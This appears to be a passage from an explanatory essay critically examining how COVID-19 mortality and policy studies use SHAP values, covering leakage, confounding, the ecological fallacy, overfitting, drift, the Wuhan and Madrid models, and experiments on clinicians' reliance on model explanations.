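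Cavallaro and colleagues mostly write of associations, and their explanations of the intensive-care results are the most thoughtful in the three studies. But they define a SHAP value as the "impact" of a characteristic "on the outcome for the patient", when it is the characteristic's contribution to the model's prediction. Their definition makes it easy to read SHAP values as effects that vary between patients. Snider and colleagues made the strongest causal claim of the three studies, with the least support.

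The wording matters most when patients see the explanations. Wong and colleagues put their simplified model online as a risk calculator that also shows each user a SHAP chart. The number of medicines taken was among the model's top three features in all four analyses. Someone with six prescriptions may see that their medicines raise their predicted risk and conclude that taking fewer would be safer. But in the model, the number of medicines mainly stands in for the illnesses they treat. The calculator's absolute risks also need care. The simplified model had an average calibration error of 0.089 for death among all volunteers, even though only about 0.1% of them died of COVID-19. A few extreme predictions may account for much of that error, but the people who get those predictions are the most likely to act on them.

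## Can SHAP tell which policies or social conditions drove COVID-19 deaths?

SHAP values can't settle which policies or social conditions drove COVID-19 deaths. This question is harder to answer than questions about patients because it relies on data about countries and districts. A hospital study may cover 14,000 patients, but there are only about 200 countries, each with its own government, age structure and way of counting deaths. The studies in this group still tend to end with advice to governments.

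### 156 countries in five classes

Zhou and colleagues calculated weekly case fatality rates for 156 countries, allowing 12 days between cases and deaths. They trained XGBoost models for four periods, when the original, Alpha, Delta and Omicron variants were dominant. The 35 features were two vaccination rates and 33 national characteristics, such as GDP per person, the share of people aged 65 or over and trust in government. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. R², the share of variation explained by a model, was 0.33 for the original period, 0.76 for Alpha, 0.62 for Delta and 0.58 for Omicron.

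In the Omicron model, the mean absolute SHAP value was 0.37 for the booster rate, 0.21 for full vaccination and 0.11 for the share of older people. The researchers then sorted countries by their main risk factor according to SHAP. This was low vaccination in 70 countries, heart and kidney disease in 32, ageing in 26, low GDP in 14 and other factors in the remaining 14.

They recommend a different strategy for each class, such as protecting older people first in ageing countries. They also call raising national trust a promising short-term measure, and suggest tobacco taxes, calorie labels and cleaner air for the long term. The study has no data on what happened when a country took any of these measures.

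Zhou and colleagues assign a country a main risk factor even if its fatality rate is low, so the classes are less informative than they look. Burundi, for example, is in the low-vaccination class, but they list it among the countries in that class with low overall risk. The scale of the SHAP values is also unclear. They count a feature as important if its mean absolute SHAP value is at least 0.1, citing clinical models of gout, sepsis and heart failure. With their XGBoost setting, the model predicts the logarithm of the fatality rate, so by default a SHAP value of 0.1 would raise a country's predicted rate by about 11%. In a model of a yes-or-no outcome, 0.1 would normally be a change in log-odds, so the threshold doesn't carry over.

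### How a model can recognise a country

The 33 national characteristics each have one value per country for the whole study. Any characteristic with a different value for every country, such as GDP per person, therefore identifies the country just as its name would.

Suppose 60% of the variation in weekly fatality rates is between countries, 40% is between weeks within a country, and none of the 33 characteristics influences deaths. If a researcher assigns weeks to the training and test data at random, the model can learn each country's average from the training weeks and repeat it for the test weeks, which gives an R² of about 0.6. For a country absent from the training data, R² would be zero or lower. SHAP would still divide the credit among GDP, hospital beds and trust, because the model used them, but only to tell countries apart.

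This is called leakage, because information about the test cases reaches the model during training. Zhou and colleagues don't say in the main text whether they kept each country's weeks together. If they didn't, the R² values are weak evidence that the model learned anything general. If they instead used one row per country in each period, the test set had only about 31 countries, and an R² from so few is very uncertain. A better test would have been to hold out whole countries in turn until each had been held out once.

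In *Regional Characteristics of the Second Wave*, Doblhammer, Kreft and Reinke (2021) trained boosted trees on 155 characteristics of 401 German counties, separately for five two-week periods in autumn 2020. The models fit the training counties far better than they predicted held-out ones. R² was at least 0.99 on the training counties, but on held-out counties it was between 0.17 and 0.42 for death rates and between 0.49 and 0.74 for infection rates. Even the held-out figures may be too high, because the researchers used all the counties, including the held-out ones, to pick the 20 features for this test. Neighbouring counties also have similar outbreaks, and latitude and longitude were among the top features, so a model can partly predict a held-out county from its neighbours.

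### Could a few boosters cut the fatality rate by a third?

Zhou and colleagues also simulated a 5% increase in booster coverage by changing only that input. The median fall in the predicted fatality rate was 31.2% in the low-vaccination class, 15.0% in the disease-burden class and 3.1% in the ageing class. They suggest using the model to guide vaccine allocation.

A fall of 31.2% is hard to believe. Only 0.4% of people in the low-vaccination class had received a booster, so the increase presumably means five percentage points. Even if boosters protected people perfectly, the 5% of the population who got the extra boosters would have had to account for at least 31% of deaths without them. (Preventing infections would reduce both deaths and cases, so it needn't change the fatality rate.) Boosters could have had this effect if they went to the oldest people, but the data don't show who got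 them, and anyone eligible for a booster already had some protection from the first doses.

The model has probably learned a difference between poor and rich countries. Countries with almost no boosters were mostly poor, and poor countries tended to test less, which raises the fatality rate among known cases. None of the 35 features measures testing. A small change in booster coverage can also move a country across a split in the trees and give it the predicted rate of a much richer country. Studies of individuals have shown that boosters saved lives, but this simulation is poor evidence of how many lives a country would save by giving more boosters.

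### Dividing the blame between variants, immunity and policy

*Systematic Determinants of Global COVID-19 Burden* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2025) used 38,908 daily records from 38 countries, from each country's first case to the end of 2022. The 65 features covered 13 variants, past infections, COVID-19 vaccines, routine vaccines, 16 government measures, healthcare, weather and air travel. XGBoost models predicted hospital admissions, intensive-care admissions, deaths and Rt, the average number of people each infected person infects.

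The researchers calculated each group's share of the total SHAP contribution.

| Group of features | Share for Rt | Share for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Virus variants | 24.0% | 5.5% (95% interval 1.9–15.4) |
| Past and current infections | 12.8% | 36.0% (10.3–78.6) |
| COVID-19 vaccination | 13.7% | 20.3% (6.5–58.3) |

Healthcare had the largest share for hospital admissions, at 24.0%, and weather contributed less than 5% to most outcomes. The text gives no percentage for the 16 government measures, only the statement that they "significantly shaped disease burden". The intervals for deaths are so wide that it is uncertain whether infection or vaccination ranks higher.

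Cao and colleagues divided each country's days into five consecutive blocks, trained on earlier blocks and tested on later ones. This is better than a random split because the model can't learn about a day from the day after it. But every country was also in the training data, so the test doesn't show how the model would do in a new country, although the researchers describe it as a test across "geographical contexts".

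Cao and colleagues describe some shares as percentages of the variance in deaths. But the shares are based on average absolute SHAP values, which measure how far features move the predictions, so a share of 36% doesn't mean that a feature explains 36% of the variance or caused 36% of the deaths. The shares also depend on which features the researchers chose. Suppose a lockdown halves infections and affects deaths in no other way. A model that includes recent infections can predict deaths without using the lockdown, which then has a share of 0%. If the model left out infections, the lockdown could account for most of the total. Because Cao and colleagues' model includes infections, it may understate the importance of anything that saves lives by preventing infection.

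The variant results pose a similar problem of interpretation. Cao and colleagues report that an early Omicron variant exceeded baseline transmissibility by 12.2%. They got this figure by comparing the variant's rescaled SHAP value, 0.28, with the average of 0.25, so it doesn't mean that an infected person infected 12.2% more people.

### Thresholds that mark the average

The study's most specific advice concerns vaccination coverage. Cao and colleagues report that coverage of 29.9% suppresses Rt and hospital admissions, coverage of 30.9% reduces deaths, and coverage of 72.3% reduces intensive-care admissions. They define each threshold as the coverage at which the smoothed SHAP curve crosses zero. They propose vaccination strategies aimed at "specific coverage goals".

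Because SHAP measures from the average prediction, a value of zero needn't mark a point where vaccination starts to work. Suppose that every percentage point of coverage lowers the logarithm of the death rate by 0.01, from the first point to the last. With independent features, the SHAP value of coverage is then

φ = −0.01 × (coverage − average coverage)

which crosses zero at the average coverage. If coverage was 0% on half of the days and 60% on the other half, the "threshold" is 30%, although the first and the last dose help equally. Adding another equally long period with 75% coverage would raise the threshold to 45%. The 38-country data include a long period before vaccines existed, so a crossing near 30% could easily arise in this way. The narrow confidence intervals, such as 29.8% to 29.9%, don't help, since they describe the fit of the smoothed curve and not how the threshold would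 vary with other countries or years.

Cao and colleagues conclude that preventing severe disease requires higher coverage than reducing transmission, but their threshold for deaths, the most severe outcome, is 30.9%, almost the same as their threshold for transmission.

The findings on routine vaccines are weaker still. Countries that gave more than 600,000 doses of yellow fever vaccine a year had lower SHAP values for Rt, and those that gave more than 10 million doses of measles vaccine had lower SHAP values for deaths. These are total doses, not doses per person, so only countries with very large populations pass the measles threshold. Yellow fever vaccination is routine only in parts of Africa and South America, so that feature may simply mark a handful of countries. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out confounding and that laboratory studies and trials would have to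 confirm any protection. In their abstract, they still write of "discovering dose-specific cross-protection" and recommend expanding routine vaccination to prepare for pandemics.

### When a measure that works looks harmful

Unlike age and GDP, government measures are often a response to rising deaths, so the outbreak causes the policy as well as the other way round.

In an invented example, 25 of 100 districts have a severe outbreak and 75 have a mild one. Closing bars halves any district's deaths over the next month, and officials close them mostly where the outbreak is severe.

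| District | Number | Deaths per million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe outbreak, bars closed | 20 | 50 |
| Severe outbreak, bars open | 5 | 100 |
| Mild outbreak, bars closed | 5 | 5 |
| Mild outbreak, bars open | 70 | 10 |

Districts with closed bars average 41 deaths per million, compared with 16 for the others and 22.25 for all districts. A model with bar closures as its only feature therefore gives that feature a SHAP value of about +19 where bars are closed and −6 where they are open. A beeswarm plot would show bar closures as the reason for high death rates, even though they halve deaths.

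If the model also includes outbreak severity as a feature, marginal SHAP assigns bar closures a value of −22 in a severely affected district that closed its bars. Conditional SHAP still assigns them +4, because closed bars are a sign of a severe outbreak. A researcher could therefore use the right features and a perfectly accurate model and still report the wrong sign.

In practice, nobody records severity perfectly. Cao and colleagues include recent case counts, which should reduce the bias, but governments also react to full hospitals, news from neighbouring countries and public fear. Entering 16 measures separately also makes their effects harder to separate. *Government responses and COVID-19 deaths* notes that most countries adopted most measures as a package, which is one reason its main analyses use a single stringency index, the average of nine indicators. SHAP will divide credit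 among school closures, travel bans and limits on gatherings, but if they all began in the same week, the data contain little information about which one worked.

### Countries that count differently

As in the Ontario example, wider testing lowers the fatality rate among known cases. Countries also differ in the share of COVID-19 deaths they register. If 500 people die among 10,000 known cases, a country that registers every death reports a rate of 5%, and one that registers half of them reports 2.5%. A model trained on such figures will attribute the difference to other ways the two countries differ, such as income or hospital beds. Zhou and colleagues list their use of self-reported national data as a limitation.

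Measuring excess mortality doesn't require testing patients or agreeing on a cause of death. Our World in Data's *Excess mortality* (2026) defines it as deaths from all causes compared with a projection from earlier years. Nenoff, Habershon and Mahecha trained XGBoost to predict it for 2020 and 2021 from reported cases and many national indicators, which they first compressed into a few components. Their model explained about half of the variation between countries. The compressed components contributed more to the predictions, as measured by SHAP, than the case counts and other pandemic indicators did.

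This is a better outcome than reported deaths, but it still requires a country to register deaths reliably, and it includes deaths that the virus caused only indirectly. Compressing the indicators into components reduces the arbitrary division of credit between overlapping indicators, but it makes the results harder to use because a government can't directly change a component that mixes health spending with dozens of other indicators.

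### Countries are not people

An association between groups can differ from the association between people within them, and mistaking one for the other is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose 20% of cases in a rich country are older people, of whom 4% die, compared with 0.2% of younger people. In a poor country, only 5% of cases are older people, but 20% of them die, compared with 1% of younger people. Older people are 20 times as likely to die in both countries, but the overall fatality rate is 0.96% in the rich country and 1.95% in the poor one. A model given only the share of older people will therefore assign that share a protective SHAP value in the rich country.

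This helps explain some odd results. In Cao and colleagues' study, the share of people aged 65 or over contributed only 1.7% to the predictions of deaths. Zhou and colleagues found ageing important in the Alpha and Omicron periods but not in the Delta period. Age was among the strongest risk factors for patients, and neither result is evidence against that.

Doblhammer and colleagues handled this question better than most. They found that in November 2020, the share of votes for the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) was among the features most strongly related to a county's infection and death rates. They write that their analysis "does not allow for inference regarding individuals", so it does not show that AfD voters caught the virus more often. They suggest that the vote share may indicate how willing people in a county were to follow the rules, and note that several counties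 with many AfD voters border the Czech Republic, which had very high infection rates.

### Income, work and education

Data on individual patients avoid the ecological fallacy, but not the other problems. In *Analyzing Impact of Socio-Economic Factors on COVID-19 Mortality Prediction Using SHAP Value*, Rahman, Kang and colleagues (2023) used data on 20,878 American COVID-19 patients, of whom 9,177 (44%) died in 2020. They trained XGBoost and a random forest on 90% of the patients and kept the other 10% for testing, but reported no measure of accuracy.

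Disposable household income ranked first in the XGBoost model, followed by age and employment. In the random forest, annual household income ranked first, followed by employment and education. Rahman and colleagues conclude from both models that patients with little education and a low employment score had a higher risk of dying.

The employment score is a data company's estimate of how likely a person is to have a job. Retired people presumably score low, so the score may largely be a proxy for age. Age had no clear direction in the XGBoost plot, which is a warning sign because COVID-19 kills mainly older people. The patients are also an unusual group, because the researchers included only people with an entry in a death index compiled from obituary data and presumed that those without a recorded death were alive. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset with 44% mortality isn't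 representative, and they ask for further studies before anyone uses the findings. They also suggest the work could help develop "a quick triage method", but estimated income would be a troubling input for triage even if the model were accurate.

A low SHAP value for race or income isn't evidence of equality. *Using Explainable AI to Cross-Validate Socio-economic Disparities Among Covid-19 Patient Mortality* (Shi, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) found that race had little effect on predictions for hospital patients in the Austin area. The model's inputs also included whether a patient had been admitted as an inpatient, so it could miss any disparity that came from differences in how ill patients were on arrival. Medicare insurance ranked high, probably because most people who have it are over 65, as the researchers point out.

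### Comparing similar places before and after

To find out whether a measure saved lives, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. One common method is difference-in-differences. Suppose two districts each have 10 deaths a week, and one closes its bars. A month later, the district that closed its bars has 30 deaths a week and the other has 60. Weekly deaths rose by 20 in the first and 50 in the second, so the estimated effect is 30 fewer deaths a week, if deaths would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both.

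That condition often fails in an epidemic. If infections double every week, a district with 100 gains 100 while a district with 10 gains 10, regardless of policy. *Policy Evaluation during a Pandemic* (2021) shows that difference-in-differences generally gives biased estimates for this reason, and that the bias may be large when places with earlier outbreaks also adopt policies earlier. Researchers therefore need to compare places that had similar numbers of infected and susceptible people just before the policy changed. *A trial emulation approach for policy evaluations with group-level longitudinal data* (2020) studies stay-at-home orders in US states, comparing states both by calendar date and by "case time", which aligns them by the stage of their outbreaks.

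Another design, the synthetic control, compares a place that adopted the policy with a weighted average of places that did not, with the weights chosen so that the two match as closely as possible before the policy. *Lockdown effects in US states* (2020) used a version of this method and estimated that, in the short run, states with lockdowns would on average have had about twice as many cumulative cases without them. *On the Use of Two-Way Fixed Effects Models for Policy Evaluation* (2021) reports that estimates vary drastically between settings and methods, and that some researchers attribute most social distancing in the United States to voluntary behaviour. Still, these designs have explicit assumptions that other researchers can check, for example by testing whether the places followed similar paths before the policy.

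### Description and forecasting

Country and district studies are useful when no better data are available. In late 2020, the only public information about German cases was age, sex and place of residence. Doblhammer and colleagues still showed that the second wave hit poorer counties harder as infections grew. Random forests and regressions that accounted for neighbouring counties gave similar results. Health officials could have used this finding to decide where to send mobile testing teams without knowing why those counties were hit harder.

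Forecasting doesn't require knowing causes either. In *Deep Learning Approach to Forecasting COVID-19 Cases in Residential Buildings*, Leung, Guan and colleagues (2024) predicted case counts in 360 public housing blocks in Hong Kong. They tested forecasts for 3, 7 and 14 days ahead over the two months after the period used to build the model, and found that including lasting features of buildings and their residents improved on predictions from past case counts alone. A city could use such forecasts to decide which buildings to monitor, but to decide whether to change the ventilation or the lifts, it would need to compare buildings with and without the change.

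In Zhou and colleagues' low-vaccination class, which included 22 of the 23 low-income countries, 17.1% of people were fully vaccinated and 0.4% had received a booster. Even without a model or SHAP values, these figures support sending vaccines to the countries in that class, given what trials had already shown about vaccines.

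## Can an explanation make a weak model trustworthy?

An explanation can't make a weak model trustworthy, because SHAP divides any prediction exactly among the model's inputs, whether the prediction is good or worthless. The fifth check is whether researchers validated the model on people like those it would serve, and a SHAP chart contains no evidence about that.

Suppose a study has 40 patients, of whom 20 died, and the researchers accidentally include a feature that records whether a patient's record number is even. By chance, 14 of the 20 patients with even numbers died, compared with 6 of the 20 with odd numbers. A model with only this feature predicts log-odds of +0.85 for even numbers and −0.85 for odd ones. The average prediction is 0, so these are also the SHAP values, and a beeswarm plot would show two separate groups of dots. The model's AUROC is 0.70 on these 40 patients and would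 be 0.5 on new ones, but the new patients' SHAP values would still be +0.85 and −0.85. A useless feature has about a 2.6% chance of producing a split at least this uneven, so a team that tries 50 of them should expect to find about one.

### Risk of bias in 606 models and validations

Small samples and many candidate features were normal in COVID-19 research. The final update of the living review by Wynants and colleagues assesses 381 new prognostic models and 225 validations of existing ones. The reviewers used a standard checklist, PROBAST, to judge the risk of bias, meaning the risk that a model's reported performance is misleading. They rated 29 of the 606 (5%) at low risk, 32 at unclear risk and 545 (90%) at high risk. Only seven of the 29 were new models, and the other 22 were validations from a single British study of 411 patients.

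| Fault | Models and validations affected (of 606) |
|---|---|
| Sample too small | 408 (67%) |
| Incomplete or unsuitable evaluation | 338 (56%) |
| Poor handling of missing data | 290 (48%) |
| No proper allowance for overfitting | 250 (41%) |
| No validation of any kind | 96 (16%) |

A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training data, like the record numbers in the invented study. Half of the new models learned from 414 patients or fewer, and half had 74 or fewer patients with the outcome. Researchers published a calibration plot for only 26% of the models meant for COVID-19 patients, so for most of them a doctor couldn't tell whether about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% went on to have the outcome.

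A SHAP chart can reveal some faults, but mostly not the ones found in COVID-19 models. PROBAST assesses the risk of bias in a model's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. A chart helps most with the predictors, because it may show that a model relies on information doctors wouldn't have in time. Wynants and colleagues rated only 27 entries (4%) at high risk of bias for predictors, although reporting was too unclear to judge another 193. They rated 530 (87%) at high risk for analysis. An overfitted model's chart looks like any other, so detecting overfitting requires examining the sample size and testing the model on new patients.

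### The Wuhan model outside Wuhan

One of the best-known early models was simple enough to understand without SHAP values. In *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) analysed blood samples from 485 infected patients in the Wuhan region. They selected three tests: lactate dehydrogenase (an enzyme that damaged tissue releases), lymphocytes and C-reactive protein. They reported that these predicted death more than 10 days ahead with over 90% accuracy. Their final model was a single decision tree that a doctor could follow by hand.

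Gupta, Marks and colleagues tested the Wuhan model in Britain in *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (2020). Their 411 patients came from a single centre, and 115 of them died. Wynants and colleagues list the model's C index for death in hospital as 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.67), so it may have been no better than guessing. REMS, a general emergency score that doctors had used before the pandemic, scored 0.76 on the same patients.

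When the model was re-tested in India, its predictions of severity were much less accurate than in Wuhan, but its predictions of death were not. *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* reports that the model was 65% accurate for severity and 88% accurate for death in 120 patients, compared with 100% and 81% in Wuhan. Still, 88% is hard to interpret without the death rate. If 10% of the patients died, a model that predicted survival for everyone would be 90% accurate.

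The timing of the blood samples explains part of the gap between the reported accuracy and later results. *Machine Learning Based Clinical Decision Support System for Early COVID-19 Mortality Prediction* notes that the model's F1 score was 0.97 one day before the patient's death or discharge but only 0.68 seventeen days before. Far more samples came from the final days, when the outcome is easier to predict, so they dominated the average. For example, if 900 samples came from the last few days, with 97% accuracy, and 100 came from earlier, with 60% accuracy, the overall accuracy would be 93%, but a doctor using the model at admission would get 60%.

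Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, criticises the model for predicting only whether patients died and not when, so a death on day 2 counts the same as a death on day 30. Ferreira also notes that the sample was small, which makes overfitting likely. Of the 375 patients whose records the Wuhan team published, 174 (46%) died. This equals the highest death rate among hospital patients in the studies that Wynants and colleagues reviewed, where the lowest was 8%. A model trained on the Wuhan patients will therefore overestimate the risk in most other hospitals unless someone recalibrates it.

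### Days in hospital at the triage desk

Smith and Alvarez (2021), in *Identifying mortality factors from Machine Learning using Shapley values*, reanalysed the records of those 375 patients. They wanted to help practitioners without machine-learning expertise understand a prediction for a patient arriving in triage. They trained several kinds of model on three quarters of the patients and tested them on the rest. The four most important features in both XGBoost and LightGBM were age, days in hospital, lymphocytes and neutrophils (another type of white blood cell), and SHAP also ranked these four highest.

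SHAP correctly showed that the model lowered its predicted risk for longer stays, but a patient's length of stay is not known at triage. The feature also seems to measure the whole stay, until discharge or death, so it is partly a consequence of the outcome. Some patients die within days, while others take longer to recover.

The single decision tree in the same article shows what would happen at triage. For patients aged 63 or over with neutrophils below 79 and eosinophils (a third type of white blood cell) below 0.1, it gives an 83% risk of death if the stay is shorter than seven days and 33% if it is longer. The two groups make up 9% and 10% of the sample, so about 57% of all these patients died. But at triage, every such patient has spent zero days in hospital, so the tree would give them all an 83% risk.

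Smith and Alvarez also show how the prediction for a 66-year-old who had spent seven days in hospital changes with each feature. The predicted risk falls slightly if the stay is longer than ten days. This describes the model accurately, but keeping the patient in hospital for another three days would not improve their chances.

The paper calls the four features "robust" because the models agreed on them. But XGBoost and LightGBM were trained on the same patients, so both could exploit length of stay. The test set also included this feature, so high test accuracy couldn't reveal the problem.

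The same article breaks down two predictions into contributions that add up to the log-odds, as SHAP values do. Both patients died. The model gave one a log-odds of 1.19, a 77% risk of death, and the other −1.26, a 22% risk. Both breakdowns add up exactly, and a reader could not tell from the second one that the prediction was wrong.

Smith and Alvarez had nevertheless published the evidence needed to find the fault. Anyone who checked when a hospital learns each item on their list of important features would have found a problem with the second one.

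### When a model meets a later wave

A model can also become less accurate through drift, which is a change in the patients, the disease or the record-keeping after its training data were collected. COVID-19 models were especially vulnerable to drift because new variants, vaccines and testing rules followed one another within months.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the impact of temporality on COVID-19 infection and mortality*, measured drift in surveillance records from the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. They used data from about 1.06 million people to predict infection and from 298,292 to predict death, with 20 features covering symptoms, chronic diseases and personal characteristics. They trained models on one year's data and tested them on data from the same year or a later one. Each dataset had equal numbers of people with and without the outcome, so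 guessing would be 50% accurate. The table shows the accuracy of their random forests on data from 2022.

| Training year | Infection | Death |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 56.0% | 86.5% |
| 2021 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| 2022 | 61.5% | 87.8% |

The older infection models lost almost half of their small advantage over guessing. The model from 2021 found only 48% of the infected people in 2022, while the model trained on 2022 data found 63%.

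The SHAP rankings of the infection models changed too. In 2020 the top five features were fever, age, cough, education and gender. In 2021 runny nose entered the top five and cough dropped out. In 2022 cough ranked first and sore throat entered the list. A health official who had used the 2020 ranking to write a symptom checklist would have missed runny nose and sore throat.

The same four features ranked highest in the models of death in all three years: age, hospitalisation, respiratory distress and heart disease. Chen, Qian and colleagues conclude that a model is robust when a fixed set of features dominates its predictions. Their evidence is thin because they compared only two outcomes in one state. The infection models were also barely better than guessing, and feature rankings from such weak models could change from year to year even if the disease didn't. Hospitalisation may rank highly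 because doctors admit people who are already very ill.

A model's SHAP ranking can stay the same even when its predicted risks have become badly wrong. In these records, 3.32% of infected people died in 2020 but only 0.19% in 2022. Suppose everyone's log-odds of dying fell by 2.9 between those years, enough to take a risk of 3.3% down to 0.19%. A model retrained in 2022 would have the same SHAP values as the old one, because the whole change would be in the base value. Someone who compared only the two SHAP charts would conclude that the old model still worked, although it would overestimate a typical patient's risk about seventeenfold. The accuracy figures did not show this problem either, because the balanced datasets fixed the share of deaths at one half in every year.

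*Evaluating Time Influence over Performance of Machine-Learning-Based Diagnosis* (Marques, Guedes and da Costa Abreu, 2022) looked at shorter gaps. It used records of 652,498 people with severe respiratory illness in the state of São Paulo to train XGBoost to identify COVID-19 from 12 symptoms. One version was trained on only the previous month's data, and the other on data from all earlier months. In the monthly version, fever had the largest SHAP value in October 2020 and fatigue in November. Loss of taste came second in both months, but it lowered the prediction in October and raised it in November.

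We can't safely infer that the disease changed this much in a month, because accuracy was close to 50% for most of the period and the "negative" cases were patients with a respiratory illness of unspecified cause, some of whom probably had COVID-19. Marques and colleagues also describe symptoms as raising or lowering the model's *accuracy*, whereas SHAP values show how features move its prediction. Their study is still a good reason to date every SHAP chart. The version of the model trained on all earlier months was less prone to sudden swings but slower to reflect new symptoms.

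### The Madrid model and the letter about it

*AI Predictive Model of Mortality and Intensive Care Unit Admission* (Ruiz Giardin, Garnica and colleagues, July 2025) covers 11,975 patients over three years at the only hospital in Fuenlabrada, a city near Madrid. The researchers trained a random forest on patients admitted between February 2020 and April 2022, of whom 10% died. The final mortality model had 35 features, all available when the patient arrived, so it avoids the fault in the Wuhan reanalysis. SHAP ranked age, a chronic illness score and rapid breathing highest.

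The forest's score is the share of its trees that predict death, and a score of at least 14% counts as a prediction of death. The AUROC was 0.92 in cross-validation on the training patients and 0.85 among 240 patients admitted later, between April 2022 and January 2023. That is a noticeable loss, although Ruiz Giardin and colleagues describe the model as stable across all the waves, and their SHAP values for the ten leading features changed little over time. The intensive-care model lost more, with its specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom it classified correctly) falling from 0.88 to 0.59, and the test patients included only five intensive-care admissions.

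The article reports that 21% to 25% of the patients the model predicted would die actually died. In a letter to the same journal about this model, *Significant Risks and Responsibilities in the Clinical Use of AI Predictive Models*, Boud and Hussein (2025) call this figure notably low. They worry that the model's overestimates could lead to needlessly intensive treatment and, if entered in medical records, could affect patients' insurance.

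The 21% comes from 6,737 patients whom the hospital had sent home, 34 of whom died within 30 days. The model flagged 143 patients, and 30 of them died. (The article prints 30 out of 113, but 113 seems to be the number of flagged patients who survived, since only that fits the other figures.) The flagged patients were about 40 times as likely to die as the average patient in this group, which is a good reason to phone them the next day.

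The share of flagged patients who die depends heavily on how common death is. In this group the model's sensitivity, the share of deaths it flagged, was 0.88, and its specificity was 0.983. If 10% of the patients had died instead of 0.5%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 85% of flagged patients would have died. The low share of deaths among flagged patients therefore proves neither that the model is bad nor that it overestimates risk. The threshold was 14%, so a "yes" was never supposed to mean that a patient would probably die. Checking whether the model overestimates risk requires comparing its scores with observed death rates, and the article reports no such check of calibration.

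The article reports a positive predictive value of 24% for the 240 later admissions, but its numbers conflict. It lists 43 deaths in this group, while the counts behind the 24% imply 21. With 43 deaths, the reported sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 42%.

The greater problem is how Ruiz Giardin and colleagues propose to use the model. They write that it can help predict, "yes or no", whether a particular patient will die, and they suggest software that shows this answer at triage. Patients with a "no" could go home. The proposal relies on the finding that 98% to 99% of patients with a "no" survived. But about 90% of all admitted patients in the training data survived, as did 99.5% of those sent home. The admitted patients with a "no" also had oxygen and drugs available in hospital, so their survival doesn't show that they would have been safe at home.

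In their published response, Ruiz Giardin and Garnica Alcázar (2025) argue that the model estimates risk before any treatment, and that more of the flagged patients might have died without treatment. This doesn't justify the figure. The model makes its predictions before treatment, but it learned from patients whom doctors went on to treat, so it predicts who dies despite treatment. The records don't show how many would have died without it. The reply's other points are stronger. Ruiz Giardin and Garnica Alcázar describe the output as a probability with an adjustable threshold, which is better than the yes-or-no answer in the article, and they want something like a clinical trial before any hospital adopts the model. They also state that nobody used the model on patients during the study.

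The letter calls the model a "black box" and notes that the SHAP results might not reach hospital staff. Ruiz Giardin and Garnica Alcázar reply that SHAP makes the model interpretable for the whole population and for single patients. But the software they had proposed would show a yes or no with its error rates, not a patient's SHAP values. Even with those values, a doctor could learn that age and rapid breathing had pushed a patient over the threshold, but not whether the risk was 15% or 50%, or whether the patient could safely go home.

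### What clinicians do with an explanation

A doctor who trusts a model more after seeing an explanation will make better decisions only if the model is right. Experiments therefore need to measure the accuracy of doctors' decisions as well as their trust, and the experiments that measure both have had modest results.

In a 2025 experiment in *npj Digital Medicine*, Sujeong Hur and colleagues gave 63 surgeons and physicians written cases about ordering blood for operations. The clinicians made a decision, saw a model's advice and decided again. The advice came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a written clinical explanation. On a scale from 0 (no movement towards the advice) to 1 (moving all the way), the clinicians averaged 0.50 with the advice alone, 0.61 with the SHAP chart and 0.73 with the chart and written explanation. Their trust and satisfaction rose in the same order.

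In the experiment, SHAP explanations made clinicians more likely to follow the model, and adding a few sentences in medical language increased the effect by about as much again. The experiment doesn't show that their decisions improved, and following a bad model more often would do harm.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested that possibility in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. Predictions from a good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if they came with an explanation. Predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, but the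 difference between these two effects could be due to chance.

The explanations in that experiment were heatmaps on X-rays, not SHAP charts, so the result may not carry over exactly. A ranked list that includes "age" is easier to read than a highlighted patch of bone. But the experiment did test whether doctors notice when a model reasons badly and overrule it, which is what people often hope SHAP will help them do. Most of the harm from the biased models remained even when the explanations showed the models' faulty reasoning.

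### Validated models without explanations

If explanations seldom protect users from a bad model, a hospital might do better to choose a model that has passed strict tests, without asking for an explanation. The philosophers Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a similar view, called computational reliabilism. They argue that people can be justified in trusting an algorithm's results if the process behind them is reliable, even when nobody can see how it works. *Response to our reviewers*, their reply to critics, addresses the common worries about whether reliability can replace transparency and whether it is enough for trust.

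A more modest defence of unexplained models is that explanations can be useful but aren't a condition for using a model. Doctors could see that aspirin worked, so they prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how. On this view, a COVID-19 model needs tests on later patients and in other hospitals, good calibration, a clearly stated use, and someone who keeps checking it as the disease changes. A SHAP chart would add little to these and couldn't replace them.

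The best counterargument is that validation is only as good as its data. Tests on similar records could not expose the headache artefact in the Israeli testing model or the use of length of stay in the Wuhan reanalysis. A reader of the SHAP chart could have found either fault before anyone used the model on a patient. A trial would have found it only afterwards and would have cost much more.

This argument is convincing, but it supports only a limited use of SHAP. That use helps developers and reviewers who know the data well and have time to ask how each feature entered the records, not a doctor on a night shift. A strange result should prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the model is flawed, because Carriero and colleagues showed that a sound model can have SHAP values with surprising signs.

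SHAP can give a strong reason to reject a model by showing that it relies on a feature doctors can't know in time, but a plausible chart is only a weak reason to accept one. Clinicians may have removed the implausible features beforehand, as they did at Clalit, and an overfitted model can rank age first just as a good one does. Reviewers who accept a plausible chart in place of validation therefore rely on SHAP where it is least informative.

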